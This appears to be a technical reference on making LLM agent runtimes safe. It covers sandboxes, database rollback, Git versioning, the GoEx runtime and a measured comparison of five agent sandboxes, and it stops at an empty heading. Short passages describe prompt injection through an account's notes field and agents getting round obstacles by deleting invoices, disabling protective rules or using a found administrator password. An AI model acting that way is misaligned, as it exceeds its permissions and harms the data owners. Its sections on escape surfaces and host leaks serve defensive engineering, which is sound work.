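# How ready off-the-shelf software is for running LLM-generated actions safely

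## What an action runtime does and which existing parts it is built from

An action runtime is software that carries out the actions that a large language model (LLM) generates. The model only produces text. When that text contains a command, code or a call to a web service, the runtime executes it on a real machine, collects the output and passes it back to the model, which produces the next step. A model coupled to a runtime is an agent. Developers use agents to write and test programs, query databases and do office tasks.

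Most of what a runtime needs existed before agents did. Cloud companies already ran strangers' code in containers and virtual machines, databases could cancel half-finished changes, programmers kept old versions of their files in Git, and network proxies blocked traffic to unknown addresses. *GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines how far a developer can get by connecting such components, and where new software is needed. It does this by building a runtime, GoEx, from existing parts only.

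When an agent only reads data, its failures are wrong answers. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, compare a tax agent that estimates last quarter's revenue with one that also corrects the ledgers and files the return. The more active agent's benefits accumulate slowly over many successes, while a single failure can be sudden and hard to reverse. They conclude that better average performance will not persuade users who still think a catastrophe is plausible, and that the environment around the agent has to limit the damage it can do.

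### One request and the four places it reaches

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the test accounts from a customer database, remove their names from a settings file, and email a colleague that the job is finished.

The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments, here a short script to run. According to *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), current runtimes usually check the tool call or ask the user to approve it, execute it directly against the underlying system, and load the result into the agent's memory. They treat each call as a separate request. The check may compare the tool with a list of permitted ones or test the format of the arguments.

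The runtime then starts the script as a process, which is a running program with its own memory. The process connects to the database server, perhaps on another machine, and sends `DELETE FROM accounts WHERE email LIKE '%test%'`. It opens the settings file on the local disk and rewrites it. It then contacts the mail provider, which delivers the message to a mailbox that neither the user nor the runtime controls. All three changes remain after the script ends and the process and its memory are gone.

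This script has a bug. The pattern matches every address that contains "test", so a paying customer named Testa loses her account along with the test users.

Real requests can have wider effects. In an example from Ang and colleagues, one request to a web service triggers the service's logic, which launches background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and changes the database. If the agent had deleted the accounts through the company's administration website, the runtime would have detected only the web request, not the actions it triggered.

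### Parts that confine a process

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk, the memory and the network card. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel of the physical machine is called the host kernel. An intruder who takes it over controls everything on that machine, so the main difference between sandboxes, which isolate unvetted programs, is how much of the host kernel the program inside can access.

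A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and the network. Its system calls still go straight to the host kernel, so many security experts advised against using containers for untrusted code, according to *Open-sourcing gVisor, a sandboxed container runtime* (Lacasse, 2018). The kernel can check system calls against a list of permitted ones, but Lacasse notes that it is often hard to know beforehand which calls an application will need, and that the list gives little protection when a permitted call has a flaw. The list is even harder to draw up for LLM-generated code, because the program does not exist until the model writes it.

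A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An intruder who exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of the simulated computer, but must still get past the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, to reach the host. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly. Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud division (AWS) wrote for short-lived customer jobs, provides the system inside the microVM with a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* reports a start-up time below 125 milliseconds on one type of server and a memory overhead below 5 MiB per microVM.

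A userspace kernel is an ordinary, unprivileged program that answers the sandboxed program's system calls itself, without simulating hardware. In Google's gVisor, a component called the Sentry does this. When the script opens the settings file, the call goes to the Sentry, which has no direct access to the host's files and has to open it through a second process, the Gofer. According to gVisor's documentation, the Sentry makes some host calls of its own but never passes the script's calls through. This design makes system calls slower, and some programs do not run. gVisor's developers now advertise it for LLM-generated code under the title *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*. They also make claims about its speed and density compared with microVMs, which can only be settled by measuring both on the same machine.

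### Parts that keep or restore data

A database transaction groups several changes so that all of them take effect or none does. In PostgreSQL, the client sends `BEGIN`, then its changes, then `COMMIT`. Until the commit, other users do not see the changes, and the client can cancel them with `ROLLBACK`. According to the *Transactions* chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, a statement sent without `BEGIN` is its own transaction and commits as soon as it succeeds. Only some client libraries add `BEGIN` automatically. If the script's library does not, the deletion of Testa's account commits as soon as it finishes, and `ROLLBACK` cannot undo it.

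Copy-on-write saves space by letting several versions of the same data share one copy. The system duplicates a piece only when one version changes it. Docker, a common container system, uses this method for containers that share a read-only image, giving each a thin writable layer on top. Deleting a container deletes its layer and leaves the image unchanged, which makes it an easy way to undo whatever the agent wrote into that layer, but nothing else. Docker's *Storage drivers* recommends separate volumes for data that must outlive the container. If the settings file is on such a volume, the agent's edit remains after the container is deleted.

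A Git commit is a snapshot of a project's files that a programmer can return to later. According to Git's handbook, committed work is very hard to lose, but uncommitted changes have no such protection. An agent that overwrites a file containing the user's uncommitted changes can therefore destroy work that Git has no copy of.

The last part is the allow-list, which specifies what may pass and blocks everything else. Runtimes keep one for tools, and kernels can keep one for system calls. The egress allow-list, which specifies the outside addresses a sandboxed program may contact, matters most for data leaving the machine. In the example, it has to include the mail provider, so it can't restrict who receives a message sent through that provider or what the message contains.

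### Where the harm comes from

The deletion of Testa's account is a plain mistake by the model. Ordinary software guards against such mistakes by relying on a person to check an action before it happens. Patil and colleagues illustrate this with an email assistant that sends a sensitive message to the wrong recipient. The mail service was safe enough as long as a human read the address before clicking "Send", but the assistant removes that check. An approval prompt restores human review, but the person now has to review code. Patil and colleagues argue that people judge results more easily than code they have not yet run. The Testa example supports this, because the pattern `'%test%'` looks reasonable in an approval window, whereas a list of the deleted accounts shows Testa's name at once. Reviewing the result afterwards is acceptable only if somebody can still reverse the action or has limited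 its damage in advance.

Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, anyone who can register an account could write a request in its notes field to send the customer list to an outside address. If the model follows that request while looking for test accounts, the database receives a well-formed query under a valid password. Access controls establish whose credentials a program holds, but they rely on the assumption that the program has a trusted author and does what the credential holder intends. Prompt injection breaks that assumption. Databases, Git and mail services still largely depend on it, although makers of cloud sandboxes gave it up years ago. AWS lists among Firecracker's principles that customer workloads count as "malicious (shall be defended against)".

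A capable agent can also cause harm while doing its job. If the database refuses the deletion because old invoices refer to the accounts, an employee would probably stop and ask. The agent may instead delete the invoices first, switch off the rule that protects them, or use an administrator's password it found in the settings file. Nobody has attacked the agent, and each step does bring the task closer to completion. Agents get through long tasks by this kind of trial and error, which conflicts with the expectation that changes are slow and rare. Ang and colleagues give the example of databases that offer branches, which are separate writable versions of the data. These databases were designed for a few long-lived branches made by people, but an agent exploring alternatives creates hundreds or thousands of short-lived ones. Nightly backups rely on a similar expectation, but an agent can make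 a great many changes between two backups.

The harms and assumptions don't match up exactly, because an unreviewed mistake also does more damage when changes come fast. The choice of safeguards depends more on whether a harm comes from a mistake or from an attacker or agent getting around obstacles. Mistakes occur more or less anywhere, so a filter that catches most of them is useful. An attacker who writes injected text looks for gaps in the filter, and an agent that works around obstacles may find the same gaps without specifically looking for them.

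### Containment and recovery

Containment limits what an action can reach, and recovery restores what it changed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead separates enforcement, which constrains an action before it occurs, from isolation, rollback and compensation, which deal with its effects afterwards. Isolation fits better under containment, since it has to be in place before the script starts. The four places in the example need different parts for containment and for recovery.

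| Where the action lands | What can limit its reach | What can restore the earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Container, userspace kernel or microVM | Ending the process, or returning to a saved copy of its memory |
| Settings file | Giving the sandbox access to one folder only | A Git commit or a copy-on-write layer |
| Customer database | A database account with narrow permissions | Rollback before the commit, a backup after it |
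| Colleague's mailbox | An egress allow-list, or permission to read mail but not send it | Nothing dependable |

Running the script in the strongest microVM available would stop it from damaging the host. It would still delete Testa's account, because the task requires a database connection, and that connection works from inside the microVM. Chen and colleagues note more generally that a sandbox protects the host but does not determine which of its outputs to keep or release. Patil and colleagues add that containers are a poor fit when the user wants the agent to change the user's own system.

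Containment is still worthwhile because it does not depend on the model behaving well. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, rates sandboxes highly because they restrict the impact of malicious output even when an attacker has corrupted the model's reasoning. It also notes that limiting the number of actions reduces harm but cannot prevent a single high-impact action. Sending an email with the customer list attached would be one such action.

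Without containment, even excellent recovery cannot undo that email. An administrator can restore the accounts from a backup, but the list stays in the stranger's mailbox. The only option left is compensation, a new action meant to cancel the effect of an earlier one, such as a second message asking the recipient to delete the first.

Recovery also needs a trigger. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) combines both approaches in two layers: a policy sorts each command into safe, unsafe or uncertain before it runs, and checkpoints, which record the state of the file system, make it possible to restore that state afterwards. In its formal model, *S*ₜ is the state of the agent's environment at time *t*, and Δ_C is the change that a command *C* makes. The next state is *S*ₜ + Δ_C if the command succeeds and *S*ₜ if it fails. This rule handles a script that crashes halfway,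 but it doesn't undo the deletion of Testa's account, because the database reports no error and the deletion counts as a success. A person or a further check has to notice the wrong result while the old state still exists.

Restoring only one place can cause new problems. If the administrator recovers the database but forgets the settings file, the accounts exist again but are missing from the settings, and the colleague has an email saying the accounts are gone.

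### Three questions and a scale of readiness

The same three questions apply to every case that follows. Does the part contain damage by keeping actions inside it from reaching what the user wanted to protect? Can it restore the earlier state, and if so, how much of it and for how long? Does it keep working when agents make many fast changes, run code that nobody has read, and persistently try to get past whatever blocks the task? A maker's documentation can usually show that a function exists, but it takes a measurement or an incident to show whether it keeps working under these conditions.

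The answers lead to one of three readiness grades. The grades are this reference's own yardstick and no industry standard stands behind them.

- Ready as shipped: a developer installs the part, and its default settings do the job.
- Ready with configuration and connecting code: the mechanism exists, but somebody has to set it up and write the code that calls it at the right moment, for instance code that opens a transaction before the agent's first statement and commits only after a check of the affected rows.
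- New software needed: no setting and no code around the part closes the gap, so somebody has to change the part itself or write another.

Each grade applies to a part only in a particular job. The same part may contain damage well but restore nothing, and a tool that works for a programmer making ten changes a day may need replacing for an agent making ten thousand.

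## GoEx: a runtime built only from existing parts

GoEx, short for Gorilla Execution Engine, is an open-source runtime that Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in April 2024. It is part of Gorilla, their project for training language models to call web services. In a November 2024 lecture, *Teaching LLMs to Use Tools at Scale*, Patil (2024) showed a slide with the question behind GoEx: "Can we build GoEx using tools available today?"

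GoEx is a runtime for agents that have access to a user's accounts and work with little supervision. It treats the model as untrusted. If a user withheld all credentials from the model, it could not send a message or change a record.

### Checking the result instead of the code

Patil and colleagues call checking an action before it runs "pre-facto validation" and checking its outcome "post-facto validation". They prefer post-facto validation, mainly because code is hard to read, and compare it to judging a cake by tasting it rather than by checking the recipe. They concede that checking the process may be better for an audit report, and they describe their preference as "somewhat philosophical".

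The argument depends on somebody noticing a bad result in time. When a model works deep inside other software, feedback arrives late, and further steps may already have built on the mistake. In the lecture, Patil gives the example of an online shop where separate functions fill the cart, check out, dispatch the order and look for fraud. The customer sees only the final result. If the agent ordered the wrong item, removing it from the cart doesn't help once the parcel has shipped.

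GoEx therefore backs up the late check with two safeguards.

### Undo and damage confinement

How well an undo works depends on how much access the runtime has. An administrator can save old states of a database or a disk, but a Gmail user cannot save the state of Gmail. Patil and colleagues suggest that the runtime keep its own copy of a message before deleting it. Because such copies take up space, Patil and colleagues propose grouping actions and saving the state only at certain points. The user can then undo a whole group, but not each step individually.

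Patil and colleagues also want users to be able to require that a whole task either succeeds or leaves nothing changed. For the request to delete test accounts, edit a settings file and email a colleague, the runtime would restore the accounts if the edit failed. The released software doesn't support this. According to its instructions, each command handles one type of action (a service call, a database operation or a file operation), so the user would have to issue three commands and undo each one separately.

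Damage confinement is for actions that cannot be undone. Patil and colleagues define it as a way to express how much risk a user accepts. A user may let an agent order pizza, even though the pizza could go to the wrong address, but not let the agent access a bank account. In practice, this means setting permissions, such as letting the agent read mail but not send it. Damage confinement therefore differs from a sandbox, which protects the machine. A permission limits only the kind of action, so an agent that may send mail may send it to anyone, and the worst-case damage depends on what the mailbox contains.

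### Calls to web services

One of the paper's examples is a request to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service. The user first logs in to Slack in a browser and authorises GoEx through OAuth, a standard that lets a service give a program a token with limited permissions to use in place of the user's password. Some services instead use an API key, a fixed string that the user copies into GoEx.

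GoEx stores these secrets on the user's device. Before each action, it searches the user's prompt for the name of a service and releases only the matching credentials. For example, the word "slack" releases only the Slack token. The model then either writes the code for the call or picks a function supplied by the developer and fills in the arguments. GoEx starts a Docker container, makes the token file available inside it and runs the code there.

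The model should never receive the secret. Patil and colleagues propose symbolic credentials, where the prompt contains a dummy key and the runtime keeps the real one. For Slack, the model receives only the path of the token file. According to the released package's instructions, also by Patil and colleagues, OAuth tokens stay hidden but a raw API key is "passed on to the LLM during prompting", so the company that hosts the model receives the key. Symbolic credentials stop a secret from leaking through the prompt, but the code that the model writes can still misuse it, because that code needs the real token to contact Slack.

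To undo a call, GoEx looks up the reverse call in a table called the reversion set. If the table has no entry, GoEx asks the model to generate a reverse call, then records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees nothing. Their principle is that the model may be wrong at most once for each type of call.

That may be acceptable for chat messages, but a single failed reversal of a bank transfer can be expensive. One success is also weak evidence that the same undo will work for the next call. Suppose the agent sends one message, the generated undo deletes one message, and the table records a success. If the agent later sends three messages, the same undo leaves two in place. The paper acknowledges this problem, and GoEx lets developers decide whether an entry must match only the name of a call or all its arguments as well.

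Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table by hand and restrict the model to functions they know to be reversible. This mode, the strictest in GoEx, is labeled in the package as a beta version that covers only a few Slack functions.

Even a correct reverse call may not undo all of an action's effects. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the user has the authority to write it back, and no outside party has seen or acted on the changed state. Deleting a Slack message does not meet the last condition if an outside recipient has already read it.

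### One database change, undone in two ways

For databases, GoEx gives the model the schema, which lists the tables and their columns, but not the rows. It keeps the database password on the user's device and runs the generated statement itself. The user chooses between two kinds of undo, which Patil and colleagues call reversal and versioning.

The package's demonstration includes a request to add 500 to everyone's balance. Suppose Ann has 100 and Ben has 250, and the user meant to type 50.

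With reversal, the model produces the statement and its opposite:

`UPDATE users SET balance = balance + 500`

`UPDATE users SET balance = balance - 500`

GoEx then tests whether the second statement undoes the first. Copying the real database into a container would take too many resources, so the model writes a tiny database with the same schema and a few invented rows. GoEx runs both statements on it and reports to the user that, in this case, the second does undo the first.

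On the real database the change takes effect at once, giving Ann 600 and Ben 750. Before the user notices the error, Ben spends 30 and Cara opens an account with a balance of 0. The undo then subtracts 500 from everyone. Ann is back to 100 and Ben has 220, which correctly reflects his purchase, but Cara has minus 500. The test could not reveal this because nobody else was using the miniature database.

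With versioning, GoEx opens a transaction, runs the same update and waits. The user can inspect the new balances while everybody else still sees 100 and 250. If the user rejects the change, GoEx sends `ROLLBACK` and the database discards it. The database guarantees this undo, which does not depend on the model's skill because it uses no generated statement. However, Ben's purchase would change a row that the open transaction has already changed, so it cannot go through until the user decides. Once the user commits, versioning cannot undo the change. Reversal lets everyone continue working and remains available later, but it relies on a generated statement that Patil and colleagues admit may behave unexpectedly.

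The faulty deletion of the customer Testa's account shows a more basic weakness of reversal. Undoing a deletion requires inserting the deleted rows again, but the model has seen only the schema, so it cannot restore Testa's record unless the original statement first copied the rows elsewhere. The test on the miniature database may still succeed, because the model invented the rows there and can easily write a statement that puts them back. That success would not show that the reversal works on the real table.

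Versioning would handle this case well if the user checks the deleted rows before committing. It has advantages of both kinds of validation because the user judges an actual result before it replaces the old state. For a single database that supports transactions, this part is ready with configuration and connecting code, such as GoEx.

Small experiments by Waghmare and Sufi support the doubts about reverse operations. They tested undo procedures on SQLite, one of the two databases that the GoEx package supports, but did not test GoEx itself. In one case, a tool created a table, another user added a row, and the undo dropped the table. This returned the database to its state before the agent acted, so a comparison with that state would not have revealed that the other user's row had been lost.

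### Files

File operations follow the same pattern. GoEx first lists the contents of the chosen directory and all its subdirectories for the model. It rebuilds this list for every file request, which becomes slow when an agent makes many small changes in a large project.

GoEx uses Git for versioning. Git tracks only the directory where it is set up, so GoEx confines file operations to a path inside a Git repository. Git's history can take up a lot of space for large directories, so above a default threshold of 200 MB, GoEx checks whether to use Git LFS, an extension for large files. Patil and colleagues wanted GoEx to run on ordinary machines, so they left file systems with built-in histories to future work.

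For reversal, the model again writes an action, an undo and a test. GoEx gives a container read-only access to the directory, copies the contents inside the container, and runs the action and the undo on the copy. It then compares the copy with the original. This test is better than the one for databases because it uses the user's real files. Its weak point is the comparison, which the model also designs. Depending on the operation, the comparison may cover every file's contents or only the file names. If an agent emptied a settings file and the undo failed to restore its contents, comparing names would not reveal the failure.

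Later changes can also make an action hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit after somebody else had worked on the same file. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. A rule that restored the copy only if nobody else had changed the file avoided that loss but left the agent's edit in place. Merging the versions worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. The experiments used short, artificial text files and no simultaneous writers, so they show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs.

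### Where both safeguards run out

Containers are poorly suited to changes to the user's own system, such as new network settings, and Git does not track those settings. GoEx can test file changes on a copy before applying them, but it has no way to do this for the rest of the operating system.

Email is the paper's own example of an action that can't be undone, so safety there depends entirely on damage confinement. The released design confines damage by searching the prompt for a service's name. This method is crude. The request "email Maria that I have left the Slack channel" would release the Slack token as well, although the task needs only the mail account. "Let the team know I'm ill" names no service, so it would release nothing. The paper presents the search as a starting point, and developers can replace it with a better method.

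The search examines only what the user typed, so a web page that mentions the user's bank cannot make GoEx release the bank's key. But injected text can still lead the agent to misuse credentials that the user's request has legitimately released. If the agent reads a malicious message while working in Slack, the code it writes next already has a valid Slack token.

GoEx uses an ordinary Docker container, which shares the host kernel. Patil and colleagues mention virtual machines as an alternative and recommend restricting the network, but they do not test the container against attacks. Their paper reports no measurements, such as how often a generated undo works, how often the tests on miniature databases miss a faulty undo, or how long the checks take. GoEx therefore shows that a developer can assemble a runtime from existing parts, but not how reliable that runtime is.

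### A later version that asks for permission

Patil's doctoral dissertation, *Teaching Large Language Models to Use Tools at Scale* (2024), describes a revised GoEx that replaces the search for service names by having the model propose both a call and the scope it needs. A scope is a specific permission that a service attaches to a token, such as read-only access to Gmail. GoEx shows the user a plain description of the scope, and the user can grant it once, for the session or permanently.

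The difficulty is choosing a scope just large enough for the task. Patil tested this on 2,790 requests, drafted by a language model and checked by people, covering 250 services. Given only two examples, GPT-4 requested excessive permissions in 22.9% of cases. Adding the service's documentation to the prompt reduced this to 1.7%. The best method, asking the model ten times and taking the scopes most answers agreed on, reduced it to 0.5%.

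These figures assume that the user approves every request, so they are the worst case for a careless user. The dissertation says the result carries over to other models, but its table shows 2.0% for Claude 3 Opus and 1.1% for Mistral Large with the same method. All three models date from early 2024. With GPT-4, the method found the right scope in 95.7% of cases, but in about a fifth of all cases it did so only after asking the user.

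The extra time was modest. Sending a Slack message took 18.2 seconds on average instead of 16.0, and the call to Slack itself took only 0.3 seconds. Across six tasks, the overhead ranged from 0.12% to 22.24% and was highest for shutting down a virtual machine, where the prompt had to include descriptions of 777 possible calls.

The evaluation covers permissions and overhead, but not whether undo works. The dissertation's definition of safety is also generous. An execution counts as safe if it meets any one of three conditions: it matches the user's intentions, somebody can undo it, or it stays within the permissions the user granted. An email that sends sensitive content to the wrong person would therefore count as safe if the user had allowed the agent to send mail, even though Patil and colleagues used this same accident to introduce the problem.

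The revised version also brings back approval in advance, which GoEx was originally supposed to make unnecessary. The decision is now easier, because users don't need to understand code to answer "may this program send mail from your account?" But their answer has to cover every message the agent might send under that permission.

### What service providers would have to add

Patil and colleagues end with proposals that no runtime can carry out alone. One is a wider use of dry runs, which test whether a call would succeed without changing anything. Amazon's cloud services and Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, already offer them. Under the proposal, providers would also return a preview of the resulting state, which the user could approve or reject. With such a preview, a customer database would list Testa among the accounts about to be deleted. The preview would give services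 something close to what an open transaction gives a database.

The GoEx paper also proposes that agents send a session identifier with their calls. A provider could then tell which calls came from an agent, log them and possibly roll back everything under one transaction number. Because agents tend to chain many calls together, the paper recommends that providers state which calls a program can reorder or group without changing the result.

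GoEx implements none of this, but a recent benchmark indicates why the provider's help matters. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when a service carries out a request but the confirmation gets lost. The agent receives an error and cannot tell whether, for example, a customer has already paid. It may charge the customer twice if it tries again, or try to cancel a payment that never happened if it attempts an undo.

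Without faults, the agents completed 83.54% of the runs. When the confirmation got lost, they recovered correctly in only 46.72% of the cases they could otherwise complete. The main experiment used two small Llama models, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap with commercial models.

One remedy was an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request. In the three test workflows where the server checked these keys, the agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. Six other workflows had no protection against duplicates, and sending a key made no difference there. *EvoUndo* (2026) lists GoEx among earlier reversible runtimes. Sah and colleagues also tested a restricted form of the EvoUndo system, which kept a journal on the agent's side but could not query the service and had no prepared reverse calls. It recovered in 43.89% of cases, compared with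 42.77% for simply retrying.

The same would probably happen to a session identifier if only the runtime used it. Services that offer neither previews nor a way to recognise repeated calls need new software, and their providers have to supply much of it.

### What became of GoEx

The GoEx package on PyPI, the standard download site for Python software, has had one release, and its version number, 0.0.1, suggests a research prototype. It can log in to Gmail, Slack, Spotify, GitHub and Dropbox through OAuth and work with SQLite and MySQL databases. The code is part of the larger Gorilla repository. *gorilla*, an overview page by the software agency DEV.co, lists the repository's last update as 13 April 2026, its latest release as July 2025, and 264 open issues. The repository also contains models and a popular leaderboard for function calling, so these dates don't show whether anyone still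 develops GoEx.

GoEx's ideas have outlasted its code, and later designs mostly replace the part that relied on the model's guesses. *Parallax* (2026) saves the state before any destructive action and restores it when needed, so no model has to invent an undo. It doesn't guarantee recovery from effects outside its own environment. *POLAR* (2026) keeps something like GoEx's table of reverse calls but distinguishes true inverses from compensation. Each reverse step receives a score between 0 and 1. A true inverse scores *w*, the weight given to the annotation that describes it, while compensation scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* is what the user does not get back. Irreversible steps and outside side effects score 0. According to Waghmare and Sufi, the system rejects calls that score too low before they run.

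The number of actions in that last group depends on the tools an agent has. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They judged that 203 do more than read, and put 115 of those in the most severe of five classes, which includes anything that delivers content to outsiders. The labels are drafts. One of the two researchers reviewed some of them with AI assistance, agreed with only about half, and moved most of the rest into a more severe class.

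## Five sandbox products measured on one machine

Patil and colleagues never tested how well GoEx's Docker container protects the host. Developers who want more protection can choose among several sandboxes made for agents. In a May 2026 preprint, two researchers compared five of them on a single server: E2B, Arrakis, microsandbox, gVisor and Daytona. They left every product at its default settings, so the results reflect its makers' choices as well as its underlying technology.

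Each product has an engine, the program that keeps generated code away from the host kernel. E2B uses Firecracker, Arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor and microsandbox uses libkrun, all of which run microVMs. gVisor is a userspace kernel and serves as its own engine. Daytona uses runc, the program Docker uses to start containers. A product can be much worse than its engine if its makers configure the engine badly or stop updating it.

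### What each engine puts in between

Daytona's containers send their system calls straight to the host kernel, whereas gVisor places the Sentry between the two, and the microVM products place an inner kernel and a hypervisor there. Some engines also filter the host calls that an intruder could make after taking over the Sentry or the hypervisor. gVisor's filter allows 84 of Linux's more than 400 system calls, and Firecracker's allows 55. Cloud Hypervisor filters nearly all of its threads, but libkrun has no filter of its own.

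### One operator and one hostile program

The researchers assume that a single operator runs code on its own server and that the code tries to break out. They took this scenario from guidance by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The scenario fits a company that runs its own agents and worries about prompt injection or a model that works around obstacles.

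The study did not examine whether one customer's code can spy on another's, so it does not fit a cloud provider that runs many customers on one machine. It also leaves out side channels, which are leaks through shared hardware such as the processor's cache. Published tests have shown such leaks between Firecracker microVMs, so a cloud provider can't ignore them.

The scenario also assumes that the sandbox has no outside network access. The script that deletes test accounts and emails a colleague could not work under that condition, since it has to contact a database and a mail provider. The results therefore concern only the server that the sandbox runs on. The researchers also did not test recovery.

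Tests run inside the sandboxes showed how much contact the code has with the host kernel, what it can learn about the host, and which protective layers are in place. The information on known flaws, updates and automated testing came from public records and source code. The tests ran on a rented server with a six-core processor and 64 GiB of memory. All 140 tests for leaked information ran within 401 milliseconds, so the host's state had little time to change between products.

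| | E2B | Arrakis | microsandbox | gVisor | Daytona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | Firecracker | Cloud Hypervisor | libkrun | gVisor | runc |
| Type | microVM | microVM | microVM | Userspace kernel | Container |
| Different host system calls under a heavy workload | 13 | 8 | 25 | 41 | 62 |
| Risky kernel features within reach, out of 14 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Host details leaked in 28 probes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
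| Protective layers an operator cannot add | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Published engine flaws in 24 months | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Days without an engine update | 399 if self-hosted | 471 or more | Updates every 1–3 months | 0 | 0 |

### Contact with the host kernel

The number of different system calls that reach the host depends largely on the type of engine. A hypervisor makes few kinds of call because it mostly moves data between simulated devices and real files. In a container, every kind of call the workload makes reaches the host.

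The table counts only calls made during the test. An intruder who has taken over the engine can make any call the filter allows, which raises the number from 13 to 55 for E2B and from 41 to 84 for gVisor. libkrun has no filter, so microsandbox's count of 25 is not an upper limit.

The researchers also chose 14 kernel features with a history of serious flaws and checked which ones a program in the sandbox could reach. Arrakis has the worst result on this test, despite having the best for system calls. One reason is that its default image lets programs inside the microVM start their own virtual machines. The researchers confirmed this with harmless queries and did not try to break out. They planned to inform Arrakis's maintainers before publication, and the May version records no reply.

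Microsandbox and Daytona both have 11 features within an intruder's reach. Daytona's belong to the host kernel, but in a microVM like Microsandbox they normally belong to the inner kernel, so an intruder who exploits one still has to get past the hypervisor.

gVisor has the lowest count, partly because the Sentry simply lacks some Linux features. A program that needs io_uring, a fast method for reading and writing data, gets an error. For an agent that installs unfamiliar software all day, this can be a real nuisance, and the study did not measure how often it happens.

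### What the code can learn about the host

Each of the 28 probes read one piece of system information inside the sandbox and compared it with the host's. E2B and microsandbox leaked nothing. Arrakis revealed the processor model. gVisor revealed the host's memory size and its product name, which on a rented server can identify the cloud company.

Daytona's ten leaks included the host's kernel version and disk serial numbers. The serial numbers permanently identify a machine, so a hostile program could recognise a server it had run on before. The kernel version helps an intruder work out which known flaws are still unpatched.

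The causes of the leaks matter more than the small differences in their number. Arrakis's leak comes from a setting an operator can change, while gVisor's come from two files the Sentry does not yet imitate. Daytona leaks so much because containers share the host kernel and much of its system information. One of its ten leaks depended on leftover disk connections on the host and was absent in an earlier run.

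### Adding further protection

Linux lets an operator put extra restrictions on a process, such as a filter for system calls or a limit on how many new processes it can start. The researchers examined seven of these restrictions, although one, SELinux, could not run on the test server. gVisor has four in place by default, E2B has two, Arrakis and Daytona have one each, and microsandbox has none.

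The paper does not rank the products by this count, because the layers have different roles. gVisor consists largely of such restrictions, so removing them would remove the sandbox. In a microVM, they are a second line of defence behind the hypervisor. According to the paper, it is fairer to count the layers that an operator cannot add without changing the product's source code.

The three microVM products block no layers. gVisor blocks one, because it discards the setting for AppArmor, a Linux system that restricts what a program may do. Daytona blocks five. Its source code always starts the container in privileged mode, which switches off several of Docker's usual protections and rules out four of the layers. The fifth is the limit on the number of processes, for which Daytona has no setting, so an agent's faulty script that keeps starting copies of itself could overload the server.

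Daytona's results are a poor guide to containers in general, because an ordinary Docker container, like the one in GoEx, does not run in privileged mode and keeps Docker's standard filter. The missing layers of protection are mainly a choice by Daytona's developers, but the leaks come mostly from the shared kernel and would largely appear in other containers too.

On this reference's scale, Daytona needs new software for the blocked layers because no setting restores them. Restoring the process limit would take one new field and one line of code, but removing privileged mode would require changes throughout the part of Daytona that runs the containers.

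The researchers mostly inferred from the microVM products' source code that an operator could add the missing layers. They did not install these layers and check that the sandbox still worked. They expect problems with user namespaces, which take away a process's real administrator rights, because a hypervisor may need some of those rights to use the processor's virtualisation features.

### Known flaws and the search for unknown ones

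Between May 2024 and May 2026, the five engines together had 11 published security flaws. All four flaws in runc, both in Firecracker and one of the two in Cloud Hypervisor could help a program escape to the host, but none of the three in gVisor could.

The preprint describes the two 2026 flaws in Firecracker as the engine's first of this kind, but its history of the engine lists a possible escape from before 2021. Nobody has published a complete attack using either new flaw, and the researchers ran no attacks themselves.

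Firecracker's two flaws help explain why the measurements disagree. Firecracker has the strictest filter of the five engines, but the flaws were in parts it needs to run. A filter reduces how much code an intruder can reach, but it doesn't protect against mistakes in the code that remains reachable.

The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years. A program in a container can reach every host kernel flaw that an unprivileged program could exploit. A program in a microVM reaches the inner kernel's flaws first, and gVisor handles most system calls before the host kernel is involved. Comparing only the engines' own flaws therefore makes containers look safer than they are, because most of the code that protects the host from a container is in the kernel, and runc's four flaws don't include the kernel's.

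libkrun had no published flaws, but this is weak evidence that it is safe. The code may have no flaws, which the researchers consider improbable for a project of this size. Its developers may have fixed some without announcing them, or nobody may have looked very hard. The researchers consider the last explanation the most likely. libkrun has about 2,100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of public interest, compared with about 34,200 for Firecracker.

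A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. These crashes often reveal security flaws. gVisor's developers run fuzzers continuously and publish the results. runc has two narrow fuzzing tests. Firecracker and libkrun have no public fuzzer, though Amazon probably tests Firecracker internally.

Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing tests, but its automatic checks only confirm that they compile. One of the tests covers the component in which an outside security expert found a serious flaw in 2026. Running that test regularly might have revealed the flaw earlier.

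The researchers traced five flaws in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor and found no sign that a fuzzer had discovered any of them. Fuzzing may still be useful. gVisor's developers often fix flaws long before anyone assigns them an official number, so the flaws their fuzzers catch may never appear in the public record.

Microsandbox is the hardest of the five products to judge. It has no known engine flaws, but it has also had no public fuzzing, and the researchers found no independent academic study of it.

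### How long fixes take to arrive

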